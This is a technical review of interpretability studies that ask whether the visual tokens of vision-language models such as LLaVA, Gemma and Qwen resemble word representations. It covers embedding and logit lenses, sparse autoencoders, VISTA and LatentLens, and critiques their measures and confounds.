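Fan and colleagues give two measures of how often the lens finds the right object, and they seem to conflict. In the first, the lens often recovers an image's object labels in the early and middle layers, and does better than the logit lens, in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in models from the InternVL and Qwen families. In the second, only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box retrieve its label at the input. This share rises over the first few layers and levels off at about 10% after layer 7.

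The two measures have different denominators. The high figure is the share of labels that appear among the five nearest words of any visual token in the image. The low figure is the share of visual tokens inside an object's box that retrieve the object's label. If a dog's box contains 100 tokens and two of them retrieve "dog", the label measure is one out of one and the token measure is two out of 100.

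The chance that at least one token in a box retrieves the label can be much higher than the chance for each token. As a rough calculation, if each token had an independent 2% chance, at least one of 100 tokens would retrieve the label 87% of the time. For an object covering 13 tokens, about the average in Neo and colleagues' pictures of small objects, the chance would be 23%, or 75% if each token had a 10% chance. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the true chances are probably lower.

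Chance matches also raise the label count. Five words for each of 576 tokens make 2,880 entries per image, and Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 items, so random entries would include any given label in about 9% of images. A match also counts when the token that retrieves "person" is far from any person in the image. Scoring each image against the labels of a different image would show how much of the high figure is due to chance and common words.

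The token count has the opposite bias, because it rejects many good descriptions. A patch of a dog may retrieve "fur", "brown" or "puppy" and still fail. COCO's label "traffic light" is two words, so no single vocabulary item can match it, and many patches inside a rectangular box around a bicycle show road instead. When Krojer and colleagues used a judge that accepted any fitting word, an average of 32% of visual tokens passed under the embedding lens, across 15 models and all layers.

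About 60% of tokens are alive, while about 2% of those on an object map to a word that names it. These figures are compatible because "alive" means only that a token varies with the image and lies outside the repetitive clusters. Such a token could carry a texture, an edge or a position without pointing towards a noun. Ablation studies support this reading. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing the tokens that overlap an object cut localisation accuracy to below 10% in three models and left classification correct in only 20 to 30% of cases. Removing as many tokens at random reduced accuracy much less. The models evidently depend on many object tokens that would count as failures under the lens.

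The rise from 2% to 10% is the more informative of the two figures about what each component contributes. The table doesn't change between layers, so the language model itself must be moving visual tokens towards their labels. The encoder and projector produce some tokens that already match their labels, and a few layers of the language model make these matches roughly five times as common.

### One object in one patch

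A single visual token can retrieve several words at once, such as an object, a colour and a number. To test whether the model can use them all, Fan and colleagues drew 70 images in which one small object or piece of text fits exactly inside one patch. Thirty show objects, 20 show characters on plain padding, and 20 show characters on a background of another colour. For each image, they asked the model what the thing was, what colour it was and how many there were.

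Fan and colleagues report six correctly recognised objects, and for five of these the model also gave the right colour and number. If each of the 30 object images counts separately, the model failed to recognise most of them. The success on colour is harder to dismiss, because they note that an object's usual colour does not explain it. The number is easier to guess, since the answer is "one" in all the examples they show.

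When tested on text, the model could read "Fu", "Ty" and even "Jack" from one patch, but it did much worse on strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the tokenizer splits into several items. This may be because a visual token can pass on one vocabulary item more easily than a sequence of them, which would link visual tokens to the vocabulary. However, "Jack" is also far more common than "gb" in CLIP's training captions, so frequency could produce the same pattern.

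Colour questions exposed a flaw in the test. One image showed the digit 9 surrounded by green. At the input, the digit's token retrieved "9", "integer" and "8", and by layer 16 it retrieved "9", "nine" and "September". The token retrieved no word for green at any layer, yet the model answered that the 9 was green. Its answer stayed the same when Fan and colleagues recoloured the digit blue, and changed only when they changed the surroundings.

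The model was therefore taking colour from other patches, and it could have taken other information from them too. The encoder mixes patches before they reach the projector, so information about an object confined to one patch can spread to several visual tokens. The experiment supports only the conclusion that the image input as a whole can convey several attributes of a patch-sized object. The reading of "9" does show that one token can retrieve a precise and correct word before the language model has processed it. Showing that a single token carries identity, colour and number together would require replacing the other 575 tokens with an average token and asking the questions again.

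### Letting visual tokens in later

If the language model's early layers bring visual tokens closer to their labels, a projector that can't rely on those layers might learn to do this itself. Fan and colleagues' late-entry models, in which visual tokens skip the early layers, offer a test. Entry at layer 5 raised the average score slightly. As with the removal of dead tokens, the gain came from localisation, which rose from 54.0 to 56.8, while general questions slipped from 58.7 to 58.4. With entry at layer 10, every category scored below the ordinary model.

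The share of visual tokens that retrieved an object label on entry was almost the same for every entry layer from 0 to 10, so projectors that fed later layers did not take over the labelling from the language model. In the late-entry models, the share then rose over a longer stretch of layers. This fits the view that visual tokens move towards nouns mostly inside the language model, and that this can start at a later layer without much loss. However, a projector that feeds layer 10 may learn to imitate the hidden states that words have at layer 10. The input table is a poor reference for those states, so the lens could miss an improvement of that kind.

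Fan and colleagues also retrained the model with either attention between visual tokens or their feed-forward updates switched off throughout the network. Performance on general questions again suffered little, with scores of 58.7 and 57.8, but localisation fell to 37.2 in one version and 50.6 in the other. The main results attribute the larger drop to the loss of attention, but the detailed table in the supplement swaps the two labels, so it is unclear which process matters more. In either case, localisation depends on some processing of visual tokens within the language model that a count of object names would not reveal.

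### Whether the groups hold up

The division into three groups seems least reliable when the encoder changes. The conference abstract by Fan and colleagues describes "a consistent token structure across models". Their supplement reports the same clusters in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which also uses CLIP, but no such repetitive clustering in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. The figure of 30% dead tokens is therefore best treated as specific to LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder. Label matching did work in the newer model families, so the lens depends less on CLIP than the groups do.

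*Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with using words to identify the groups, even within LLaVA-1.5-7B. A shortcut is to label a token a language-model sink if its nearest vocabulary item is "jav". This mislabelled a substantial portion of these sinks as alive, because a cluster's average can be closest to "jav" while many of its members are closest to something else. Comparing each token with the clusters' average vectors as well as with the vocabulary recovered the sinks but mislabelled alive tokens as dead, because an alive token often resembles other visual tokens more than it resembles any word. The assignments came close to the original clusters only after Kim and colleagues added an average vector for alive tokens.

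Kim and colleagues found that alive tokens form their own cluster, clearly separate from the words, which qualifies the claim that these tokens sit near text. The average alive vectors from different images had a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.99 or more for sinks and dead tokens. One would expect a lower figure for tokens that carry image content, but 0.86 is still high. The modality gap therefore separates words from all visual tokens, including the alive ones. An alive token can retrieve a fitting word across this gap without being close to it in the ordinary sense, as the earlier arithmetic with a constant offset showed.

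Researchers disagree about the role of the vision-encoder sinks. Fan and colleagues hold that the language model largely ignores them and that they contain no image-specific meaning. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, however, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that each sink receives about seven times as much attention as an ordinary visual token in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They blocked attention to the visual tokens, passed each token through all the layers on its own, and decoded the result. For 300 images of cats and 300 of people, the sinks were strongly associated with "cat" or "person", and the other tokens much less so.

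Both readouts can be right. Kim and colleagues put the similarity of the average sink across images at 0.9994. Even at that similarity, two vectors of length 40, the average for LLaVA's visual tokens, would be 1.4 apart, which is more than the length of an average word embedding. The large shared part determines the match with "igh" at the input, and the small remainder may be what the language model's layers turn into "cat". Pruning the sinks can't settle whether they carry information about the cat, because the other tokens carry it too. Luo and colleagues found that sinks alone gave strong performance on questions about the overall scene, while removing them helped with questions about detail. In Neo and colleagues' tests with small objects, replacing about three high-norm tokens per image stopped the model from mentioning the object in only 5% of cases, against 33% for the 13 or so tokens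 that covered it. These sinks are dispensable for most purposes, but they probably aren't meaningless.

Kim and colleagues also used three existing methods to discard half of the visual tokens, protecting one group from removal in each run. Protecting alive tokens raised scores on ten benchmarks by an average of 1.1 to 1.3% relative to the unprotected method. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' findings, but the comparison may not be quite equal, because if alive tokens make up 60% of the input, they cannot all be kept when half of the tokens are discarded. Protecting dead tokens made almost no difference with two of the methods. It raised scores by 0.93% with DivPrune, which keeps the most varied set of tokens it can find and so discards many dead ones.

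That gain is odd if dead tokens are useless, since each one kept takes the place of another token. Kim and colleagues suggest that dead tokens matter as a group: each receives little attention, but there are so many that together they receive about as much as the alive tokens. Their measure includes attention among visual tokens, which helps to explain why their figure is so much higher than Fan and colleagues' 8%. Kim and colleagues do not take this as evidence that dead tokens encode anything useful about the image. The gain may also arise because DivPrune, which selects for variety, keeps unusual alive tokens that make the model perform worse. The clusters are well supported for LLaVA-1.5, but a token's distance from the vocabulary does not reliably predict how much the model loses when that token is removed.

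## Testing visual tokens against features learned from text

The vocabulary tables have one row per vocabulary item, so a visual token that carries "wet fur" or "partly hidden by a fence" has no exact match. Sparse autoencoders supply reference vectors that don't have to correspond to words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label each feature, for example "birds" or "legal disputes", by looking at the text that activates it. If visual tokens resemble the hidden states of text, a few features learned from text should be enough to rebuild them.

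### A frozen language model as a fixed reference

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues ran this test on a model they built for the purpose (*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). They froze CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, a 26-layer language model from Google, and trained only a linear projector between them, much as Merullo and colleagues had done with GPT-J. The model receives each image as 256 visual tokens. Venhoff and colleagues read these tokens with the autoencoders of *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which cover every layer of Gemma 2 and were trained only on text.

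The test depends on keeping the language model frozen. When developers also train the language model on images, as Liu and colleagues did with LLaVA, its features can shift and it may develop new ones just for images, so a dictionary learned beforehand may no longer describe them. A frozen model's features stay fixed, so the projector has to express the image through features the model already has. The dictionary still isn't a perfect fit, because Lieberum and colleagues trained the autoencoders for this size of Gemma on the base model, while Venhoff and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Freezing also lowers performance. The frozen model scored 39.6% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

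Venhoff and colleagues preferred autoencoders to the logit lens because the unembedding matrix describes only the space of the final layers. An early hidden state could represent "dog" in a form that later layers must convert before it affects the output. The logit lens would miss this, but an autoencoder trained on that layer might detect it.

### Three measures that converge at layer 18

Let v be a visual token at some layer and SAE(v) its reconstruction. Two of the measures are averages over all visual tokens:

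reconstruction error = average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖²

share of active features = average number of non-zero features / size of the dictionary

If the dictionary suits visual tokens, both values should be about the same as for text. A low error alone would not show that it does, since an autoencoder might reconstruct an unfamiliar vector by activating thousands of features.

The third measure is the share of images described by at least one of their strongest features. Venhoff and colleagues discarded features active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used to produce the feature descriptions. For each image, they then took the three remaining features with the highest activation anywhere in the image and had GPT-4o judge whether at least one feature's description strongly matched something in the picture. One visual token out of 256 can be enough for a match, so this measure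 resembles the count of recovered labels in the embedding-lens experiments more than the count of tokens.

They used 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data for the first two measures and 1,000 for the third. As a baseline, they converted each example into a text-only prompt that gave the correct answer, introduced as information to consider, followed by the question. Gemma's hidden states for this text show what each measure looks like when the same content is given in words.

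All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. The error and the share of active features fell, and the match rate rose steeply. Venhoff and colleagues infer a "fundamental misalignment" between the vision encoder's outputs and the language model's early layers.

### How much of the early error could be length

The error formula squares a length without dividing by the token's length. If an autoencoder misses a vector by a tenth of its length, the error is 0.01 for a vector of length 1 and 16 for a vector of length 40. Lieberum and colleagues describe this problem in another setting, where the norms of hidden states vary by orders of magnitude between layers and parts of the model. This changes the scale of the error, so they rescaled the hidden states before training. Applying this point to visual tokens is an inference from the formula, not from measurements of Venhoff and colleagues'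 model.

The effect could be large. The average squared length of a set of vectors is their mean length squared plus the variance of their lengths. Using the norms Li and colleagues measured, this is about 3,700 for LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and 1.2 for its word embeddings. Equal relative errors would therefore make the error at the input about 3,000 times higher for visual tokens. For KimiVL, the factor would be about 40. Gemma multiplies its word embeddings by 48 as they enter the network, so its text vectors start out longer than LLaVA's and the factor may be much smaller.

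The share of active features has the same weakness. In Gemma Scope, a feature switches on only when its score for the hidden state exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a visual token faintly related to the feature scores 0.5. If the token were 40 times longer, the score would be about 20 and the feature would switch on. A long token can therefore activate many features that barely apply to it. These features also increase the reconstruction error, so dividing the error by the token's length afterwards would only partly solve the problem.

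Differences in length could make both measures approach their text values with depth even if the content of the visual tokens never changed. Lieberum and colleagues scaled the trained autoencoders back to the original size of each layer's hidden states, so the thresholds are higher in layers where text vectors are longer. Text vectors grow through the layers, while long visual tokens grow relatively little. In the earlier example, where each layer added an update of length 1, a LLaVA visual token starts out 37 times as long as a word and is 9 times as long after 18 layers. The ratio of their squared lengths falls from about 1,370 to 84.

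The match rate is more robust because lengthening a token mostly preserves the order of its strongest features. However, Venhoff and colleagues chose the top three features across the whole image, which favours the longest tokens, and in CLIP these are often sinks. The filter removes features that sinks activate in every picture, but not those they activate only in some. The rise in the match rate is still the best evidence for late alignment, and the other two measures add little without a control for length.

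A simple control would be to rescale each visual token to the typical length of text vectors at its layer before passing it to the autoencoder. This would discard little that the language model uses, since Gemma normalises hidden states before each attention and feed-forward step. Researchers could then report the fraction of variance unexplained, one of the measures Lieberum and colleagues use, which divides the autoencoder's error by the error from always guessing the average vector. A high error would still not prove that a vector is unlike those produced by text. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a linear function of the hidden state predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size on text itself.

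### Training visual tokens to fit the dictionary

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with three encoders and three frozen language models. The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA; the last two were trained on images without text. Visual tokens again aligned late in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, they never converged. The error and the share of active features stayed high throughout the network, and the match rate stayed low.

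Very long visual tokens could explain the high error and the many active features in Llama, because both measures can rise with length. Length is a weaker explanation for the low match rate, so some combinations of encoder, linear projector and language model may produce few recognisable text features at any depth.

Kravets and colleagues then developed VISTA, a training method that adds the reconstruction error at the first five layers to the usual loss on the answer, while keeping the encoder and language model frozen. With VISTA, visual tokens had text-like values from the first layer in all the language models. On 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs, the error was 6.49 for visual tokens and 6.92 for text, and the share of active features was 0.42% for visual tokens and 0.48% for text.

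The low error is weak evidence that the tokens had become like text, because the projector was trained to reduce that error and could also do so by shrinking the token vectors. The increase in the match rate is more informative, because the match rate was not part of the loss. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, the match rate roughly tripled on average across layers.

The effect on performance depended on the language model. GQA and POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there, give a representative picture:

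| Language model | Encoder | GQA, ordinary training | GQA, VISTA | POPE accuracy, ordinary training | POPE accuracy, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 42.95 | 41.00 | 81.60 | 79.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.50 | 42.10 | 76.63 | 76.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.62 | 44.16 | 83.13 | 76.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.43 | 47.27 | 83.77 | 83.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.31 | 44.47 | 76.27 | 79.23 |
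| Llama-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.03 | 51.61 | 76.63 | 84.17 |

With Gemma, the constraint usually lowered scores, by amounts ranging from less than a point with DINOv2 to between 5 and 7 points with CLIP, both on the 9B model. With Llama it raised them, in one case by more than 10 points on GQA. Kravets and colleagues suggest that it acts as a beneficial regulariser there. Under ordinary training, the Llama model had done worse on GQA than the much smaller Gemma, so the constraint probably corrected a problem with that training. The problem may have been very long visual tokens, since a LayerNorm that only shortened them also improved a smaller Llama model in Li and colleagues' experiments. Training a projector to match the length of text tokens, without an autoencoder, would show how much of VISTA's benefit comes from length.

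Kravets and colleagues also tested whether editing text features has the expected effect. In 100 COCO images, they selected the visual tokens covering an object and subtracted a feature such as "cat", or added one such as "dog". A judge model gave 2 points if the description changed as intended and still matched the rest of the scene, 1 if it changed but also included invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. With DINOv2 and the smaller Gemma, the average score was 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 after ordinary training.

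This is good evidence that the constrained tokens use text features somewhat as words do. The comparison with ordinary training is less convincing. Each edit added or subtracted ten times a feature's direction, which has length 1 in Gemma Scope. An edit of that size, at right angles to the token, turns a token of length 10 by 45 degrees but a token of length 1,000 by only about half a degree. If ordinary training left the tokens much longer, the edits would have failed there whether or not the tokens contained the feature.

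With CLIP, the encoder Venhoff and colleagues had used, the constraint didn't help editing on the smaller Gemma. The scores were 0.40 and 0.18 with the constraint, and 0.46 and 0.38 without it. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor localisation. When a top feature named an object in the picture, the token that activated it lay inside the object's box only 20% of the time, against 93% for DINOv2. They explain the difference by CLIP's training on whole-image captions, which does little to keep information about an object in the tokens that cover it. Background tokens that act as sinks, collecting information about the whole scene, would produce the same pattern.

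### Images built to match a word

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reject the view that alignment develops late and criticise the autoencoder measures as proxies. For a word such as "Jupiter", they took its hidden state at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then adjusted a plain grey image over 600 steps to maximise the cosine similarity between its vector and this target. To compute the image's vector, they subtracted the average patch vector of a grey image from each patch vector and took a weighted average of the results.

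An optimiser that can change every pixel could reach a high similarity to many targets with meaningless noise, so high similarity alone would prove little. Wybitul and colleagues therefore built the image from components at many resolutions and shifted it randomly during optimisation, which favours natural-looking content. They then showed the result to GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, and it could recognise the target concept.

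Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers. In images built from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about 70% of the seasons when they told it the category, roughly half of the animals and activities, and about 30% of the celebrations. Seasons are easier to guess by chance because there are only four. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at about 45%. Some images showed the concept's written name instead of a picture of it, but they did not count how many.

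Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers. InternVL3-8B, tested only on animals, showed no such drop, so the drop may be specific to Gemma 3. Wybitul and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because optimisation can fail even when alignment exists.

### Why both results can hold

Venhoff and colleagues measured where ordinary visual tokens lie, while Wybitul and colleagues tested whether any image can reach a target vector derived from text. The average photograph of a giraffe could lie far from the text vector for "giraffe" even if some unusual image lies close to it. If that unusual image also looks like a giraffe, the text vector must have the right visual meaning at the layer tested.

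The two tests also treat offsets differently. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole visual token, including its length and anything it shares with all other visual tokens. Wybitul and colleagues removed a shared component from each modality and ignored length. The autoencoder's dictionary can therefore reconstruct visual tokens poorly even if those tokens differ from one another along the same directions that separate words.

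A smaller experiment by Wybitul and colleagues supports this with ordinary photographs. They compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In Gemma 3's early and late layers, each word was more similar to pictures of its own fruit than to pictures of the other. In the middle layers, both words were more similar to white noise than to either set of photographs. In InternVL3, the words matched the correct fruits at every layer. The experiment covered only two fruits, but the result counts against the idea that ordinary images have no connection to words in the early layers.

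The models were also trained differently. Gemma 3's developers trained its language model on images as well as text, so image and text vectors could adapt to each other. Venhoff and colleagues kept their language model frozen, so a single linear map had to align the two. Running the image synthesis on that frozen model would show whether early alignment requires joint training.

How early an image becomes useful to the language model also varies. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared 14 vision-language models with the language models they were built from on factual questions, and 11 of the 14 had lost some ability to recall facts. In three models with large losses, a representation of the pictured entity formed too late for the layers that retrieve facts about it, while in two models with small losses it formed early enough. Recognising a particular entity may take longer than recognising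 a kind of thing. Wybitul and colleagues' method produced many recognisable animals from layer 1 but almost no recognisable famous people from any layer.

Both approaches compare an image with text at the same layer, but a different text layer may be a better match. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model most resemble text tokens at its middle layers. An autoencoder trained on layer 12 might therefore detect features in a visual token at layer 1 that the autoencoder for layer 1 misses.

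## Comparing visual tokens with words in context

If a visual token at layer 1 can resemble text at layer 12, a fair test has to compare it with text from many layers. Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens to do this, using contextual representations, which are the hidden states of words inside real phrases. Across 15 models, LatentLens returned a fitting word for an average of 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. The standard for "fitting" was generous. In November 2026, they also reported a flaw that had lowered the scores of some models.

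### How LatentLens works

Krojer and colleagues began with 2.99 million phrases from Visual Genome, a dataset of short descriptions of photograph regions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". They ran each phrase through the language model and saved the hidden states of its words at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31 in a 32-layer model). To limit storage, they kept at most 20 randomly sampled hidden states per vocabulary item at each layer. The phrases contain about 27,000 different vocabulary items, so each layer has at most about 540,000 reference vectors.

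To describe a visual token, LatentLens computes its cosine similarity with every stored vector and returns the words for the five closest vectors, each with its phrase. For a patch of a church tower, one match was "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The hidden state of "clocks" can reflect "tower", which comes earlier in the phrase, but not anything after "clocks". A patch of a building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. The input table has only one vector for "stories", whether the word means floors or novels.

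The embedding lens and the logit lens follow the same three steps of scoring, selecting and returning descriptions, but with different reference vectors.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Similarity | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | One input embedding per vocabulary item | Cosine | Vocabulary item |
| Logit lens | One unembedding vector per vocabulary item | Inner product | Vocabulary item |
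| LatentLens | Up to 20 hidden states per vocabulary item at each of eight layers | Cosine | Word and its phrase |

Each of the two vocabulary lenses uses the same reference vectors for visual tokens from every layer. LatentLens searches all eight text layers at once, so it can match a visual token at the input with a word at layer 8. Building the index takes about 13 hours per language model and 26 gigabytes of storage. A search then takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

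Krojer and colleagues examined 50 matches already judged interpretable and found that the words before the matched word improved the description in 64% of them, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

### Fifteen models and one judge

Nine of the models combined one of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with one of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). Krojer and colleagues froze the language model and the vision encoder and trained only a three-layer projector between them, on 96,000 pairs of images and long captions. The other six were released models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the 7B and 72B versions of Molmo. The first nine follow Molmo's training recipe.

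For each model, they took 100 random patches and collected the top five words from each lens at each layer they tested. GPT-5 then judged the words. It received the full image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and a close-up of the boxed region. A word passed if it named something visible in the region (concrete), something associated with the region, such as a mood or function (abstract), or something elsewhere in the image (global). A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words passed.

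Krojer and colleagues gave the judge only single words, even for LatentLens, because the judge tended to find associations that weren't there when given whole phrases. Using single words also meant that all three lenses were judged on the same kind of input.

To validate GPT-5 as the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. Its labels matched the human majority in 84.4% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. That is good enough to compare lenses whose averages differ by 36 points, but less reliable for small differences. With 100 patches, a score of 70% for one model at one layer also has a sampling margin of about 9 points either way.

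### Scores through the layers

In the nine controlled models, the success of the two vocabulary lenses depended heavily on the language model.

| Lens | OLMo-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 34–62% | 20–50% | Below 20% |
| Logit lens, early layers | Below 25% | Below 25% | Below 25% |
| Logit lens, late layers | 60–80% | Much higher with CLIP, still low with SigLIP and DINOv2 | Much higher with CLIP and DINOv2, still low with SigLIP |
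| LatentLens | Mostly 60–85%, about 53% at the final layer in some | Mostly 60–85% | Mostly 60–85% |

The logit lens results for OLMo resemble earlier results for LLaVA-1.5. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that in the 7B version, the lens did little better than random guessing from the shallow to the middle layers, and object categories emerged between the middle and deep layers. Results from these models alone might suggest that visual tokens become words late in the network. In Llama 3 with SigLIP, the logit lens found a fitting word for only 7.1% of visual tokens on average, which would suggest that they hardly ever do. LatentLens found a fitting word for 62.3% of them.

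The lenses also differ on pictures of written words. In OLMo with CLIP, LatentLens returned "couch" for a patch showing that word, while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch". The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, whose function is to predict the next token, so it can return a plausible continuation without naming what the patch shows.

Krojer and colleagues had assumed from earlier papers that visual tokens would have no readable neighbours in the input table, and they spent months on more elaborate experiments before checking with the embedding lens. In OLMo with CLIP, 40% to 60% of visual tokens did have a fitting word there, but at cosine similarities of only about 0.07 to 0.15. So the literal claim that visual tokens resemble input embeddings is weakly true in some models and mostly false in others.

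### How much of the score is easy to get

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a poor set of descriptions would score. One estimate comes from the early stages of training. Krojer and colleagues retrained the projector for OLMo and CLIP and applied LatentLens along the way:

| Training steps | Examples seen | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
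| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% | 28.1% |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% | 71.3% |

After 100 steps the projector has learned very little, so roughly 12% is a reasonable floor for LatentLens. The floor for the vocabulary lenses is probably lower, because LatentLens draws its words from descriptions of photographs, and words like "white" or "tree" fit a random picture more often than a random vocabulary item does. This would explain how the logit lens could score as low as 7% with Llama 3.

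After 1,000 training steps, visual tokens were readable in the language model's first layers but mostly unreadable in later ones, even though the model's weights never changed. The projector seems to learn first to produce vectors that look like words, and later to produce vectors that still look like words after the frozen layers process them.

Krojer and colleagues found a less favorable floor in ablations that varied the training of the same pair, OLMo and CLIP. The last column shows how many of a visual token's five nearest vocabulary items matched those in the original model.

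| Change | Interpretable tokens | Shared neighbours out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Location task, language model frozen | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Location task, language model also trained | 42.1% | 0.0 |

In the location task, the model learned to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. Interpretability fell by 30 to 34 points, and none of the original neighbours remained. The visual tokens that still passed had the same few generic words as neighbours, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A model can therefore score around 40% on this test with descriptions that carry almost no information about the image. That is more than the embedding lens averaged across the 15 models.

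Generic words also raise the ordinary models' scores. "Foreground" and "background" were the most frequent words in the judge's abstract category. Between 65% and 75% of the accepted words were concrete, depending on how Krojer and colleagues grouped the data. If the same proportions held for visual tokens, 44% to 51% of them would pass a stricter test requiring a word for something visible in the region. The real figure is probably higher, since a visual token needs only one concrete word among its five. Even then, that word might name something in one of the eight neighbouring patches.

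An experiment with smaller indexes also suggests that the test is easy to pass. Krojer and colleagues repeated the test on three of the controlled models, using random subsets of the stored vectors. With 10% of the vectors, 72.5% of visual tokens were interpretable. This fell to 67.3% with 1% of the vectors and 58.4% with 0.1%, which is at most about 4,300 vectors over all eight layers. They conclude that a smaller index makes the descriptions less precise without changing whether a token is interpretable. If so, the headline score mostly measures coarse matches and can't show how often a visual token carries anything as specific as a large tower with clocks.

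A shuffled control, in which the judge sees the words for one image with the boxed region of another, would show how often words from this corpus fit a photograph by luck. Without that control, the absolute figure of 68% is harder to trust, but LatentLens's advantage over the other two lenses is probably real, because the gap is wide and the same judge scored all three.

### What the projector has to learn

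A linear projector did as well as the three-layer one, so the match with words doesn't depend on a flexible projector. This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding that a linear map was enough for captioning. But changing the random seed replaced about half of each visual token's nearest neighbours. The new neighbours were usually similar in meaning to the old ones, so a particular word or phrase is evidently one of several that could have matched the token.

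Krojer and colleagues infer from the location task that visual tokens become interpretable only when the training task is based on language. The experiment doesn't quite isolate that cause. Choosing between "top" and "bottom" requires very little information about the image, so training did little to make the projector preserve anything else. A task that required detailed visual knowledge but no description, such as matching two photographs of the same scene, would show whether the lack of language or the lack of detail was responsible.

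DINOv2's results suggest that a vision encoder need not learn from captions for its visual tokens to be interpretable. It was pretrained on images alone, yet its tokens scored well with all three lenses in several combinations. With Llama 3, LatentLens found 77.4% of DINOv2's tokens interpretable, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP, which did learn from text. Training the projector apparently provided enough language supervision.

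The DINOv2 combinations wrote worse captions, however. A judge model gave them 4.3 to 4.5 points out of 10 for caption quality, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others. On pictures of written words, DINOv2's tokens returned generic descriptions such as "screenshot", while CLIP's returned the word itself. A coarse label is enough to pass the interpretability test but not to write a good caption. The test may also favor DINOv2 because it examines one small region at a time. Kravets and colleagues found that DINOv2 is far more reliable than CLIP at keeping information about an object in the tokens that cover that object.

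### Why early visual tokens match the middle layers

LatentLens also records which text layer each neighbour came from. In OLMo with SigLIP, most neighbours of visual tokens at the input were words at layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this jump to a later layer the Mid-Layer Leap. From layer 8 onwards, visual tokens mostly matched text at their own layer. The leap usually led to layers 8 to 16. It also appeared in all six released models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it reached only layer 4 of 28.

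They attribute both the leap and the slow change in visual tokens through the layers to the processing that the encoder and projector have already done. Shanbhag and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of text vectors were variants of the same word form instead of synonyms. They argue that visual tokens already carry meaning when they enter the language model, while words acquire it gradually. Suharitdamrong and colleagues likewise found that visual tokens carry semantic structure in the early layers, before text does.

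This is a simple explanation for why early decoding fails. The embedding lens matches a token against words that no layer has processed, and the logit lens matches it against words ready for output. A visual token at the input resembles neither. It is more like a word halfway through the network, which would also be hard to read with either tool. Failure to decode an early visual token is therefore weak evidence that the token lacks word-like content.

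The same point weakens an argument in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). The paper reports that the best cosine similarity between visual tokens and input embeddings was only about 0.1 for most patches, while the model's output at those positions was often a relevant word. It concludes that the language model translates visual tokens into text. Some conversion does occur, since the logit lens gives better results at deeper layers. But much of this may be the conversion every word undergoes on its way to the output, rather than translation from a foreign format.

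Two newer readouts support this account by using the model's own weights to translate visual tokens into words. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) passes a hidden state through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other positions, so the resulting word can come only from that hidden state and the model's weights. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the target word was among the top ten 54.7% of the time, averaged over layers and five visual tasks, compared with 25.1% for Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden state into another prompt. The word first appeared 31% of the way through the network on average, compared with 56% for Patchscopes. One matching token anywhere on the object counted as a success. The test shows that a visual token in an early layer contains enough information to produce the word, but the later layers could still be translating that information into vocabulary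 space.

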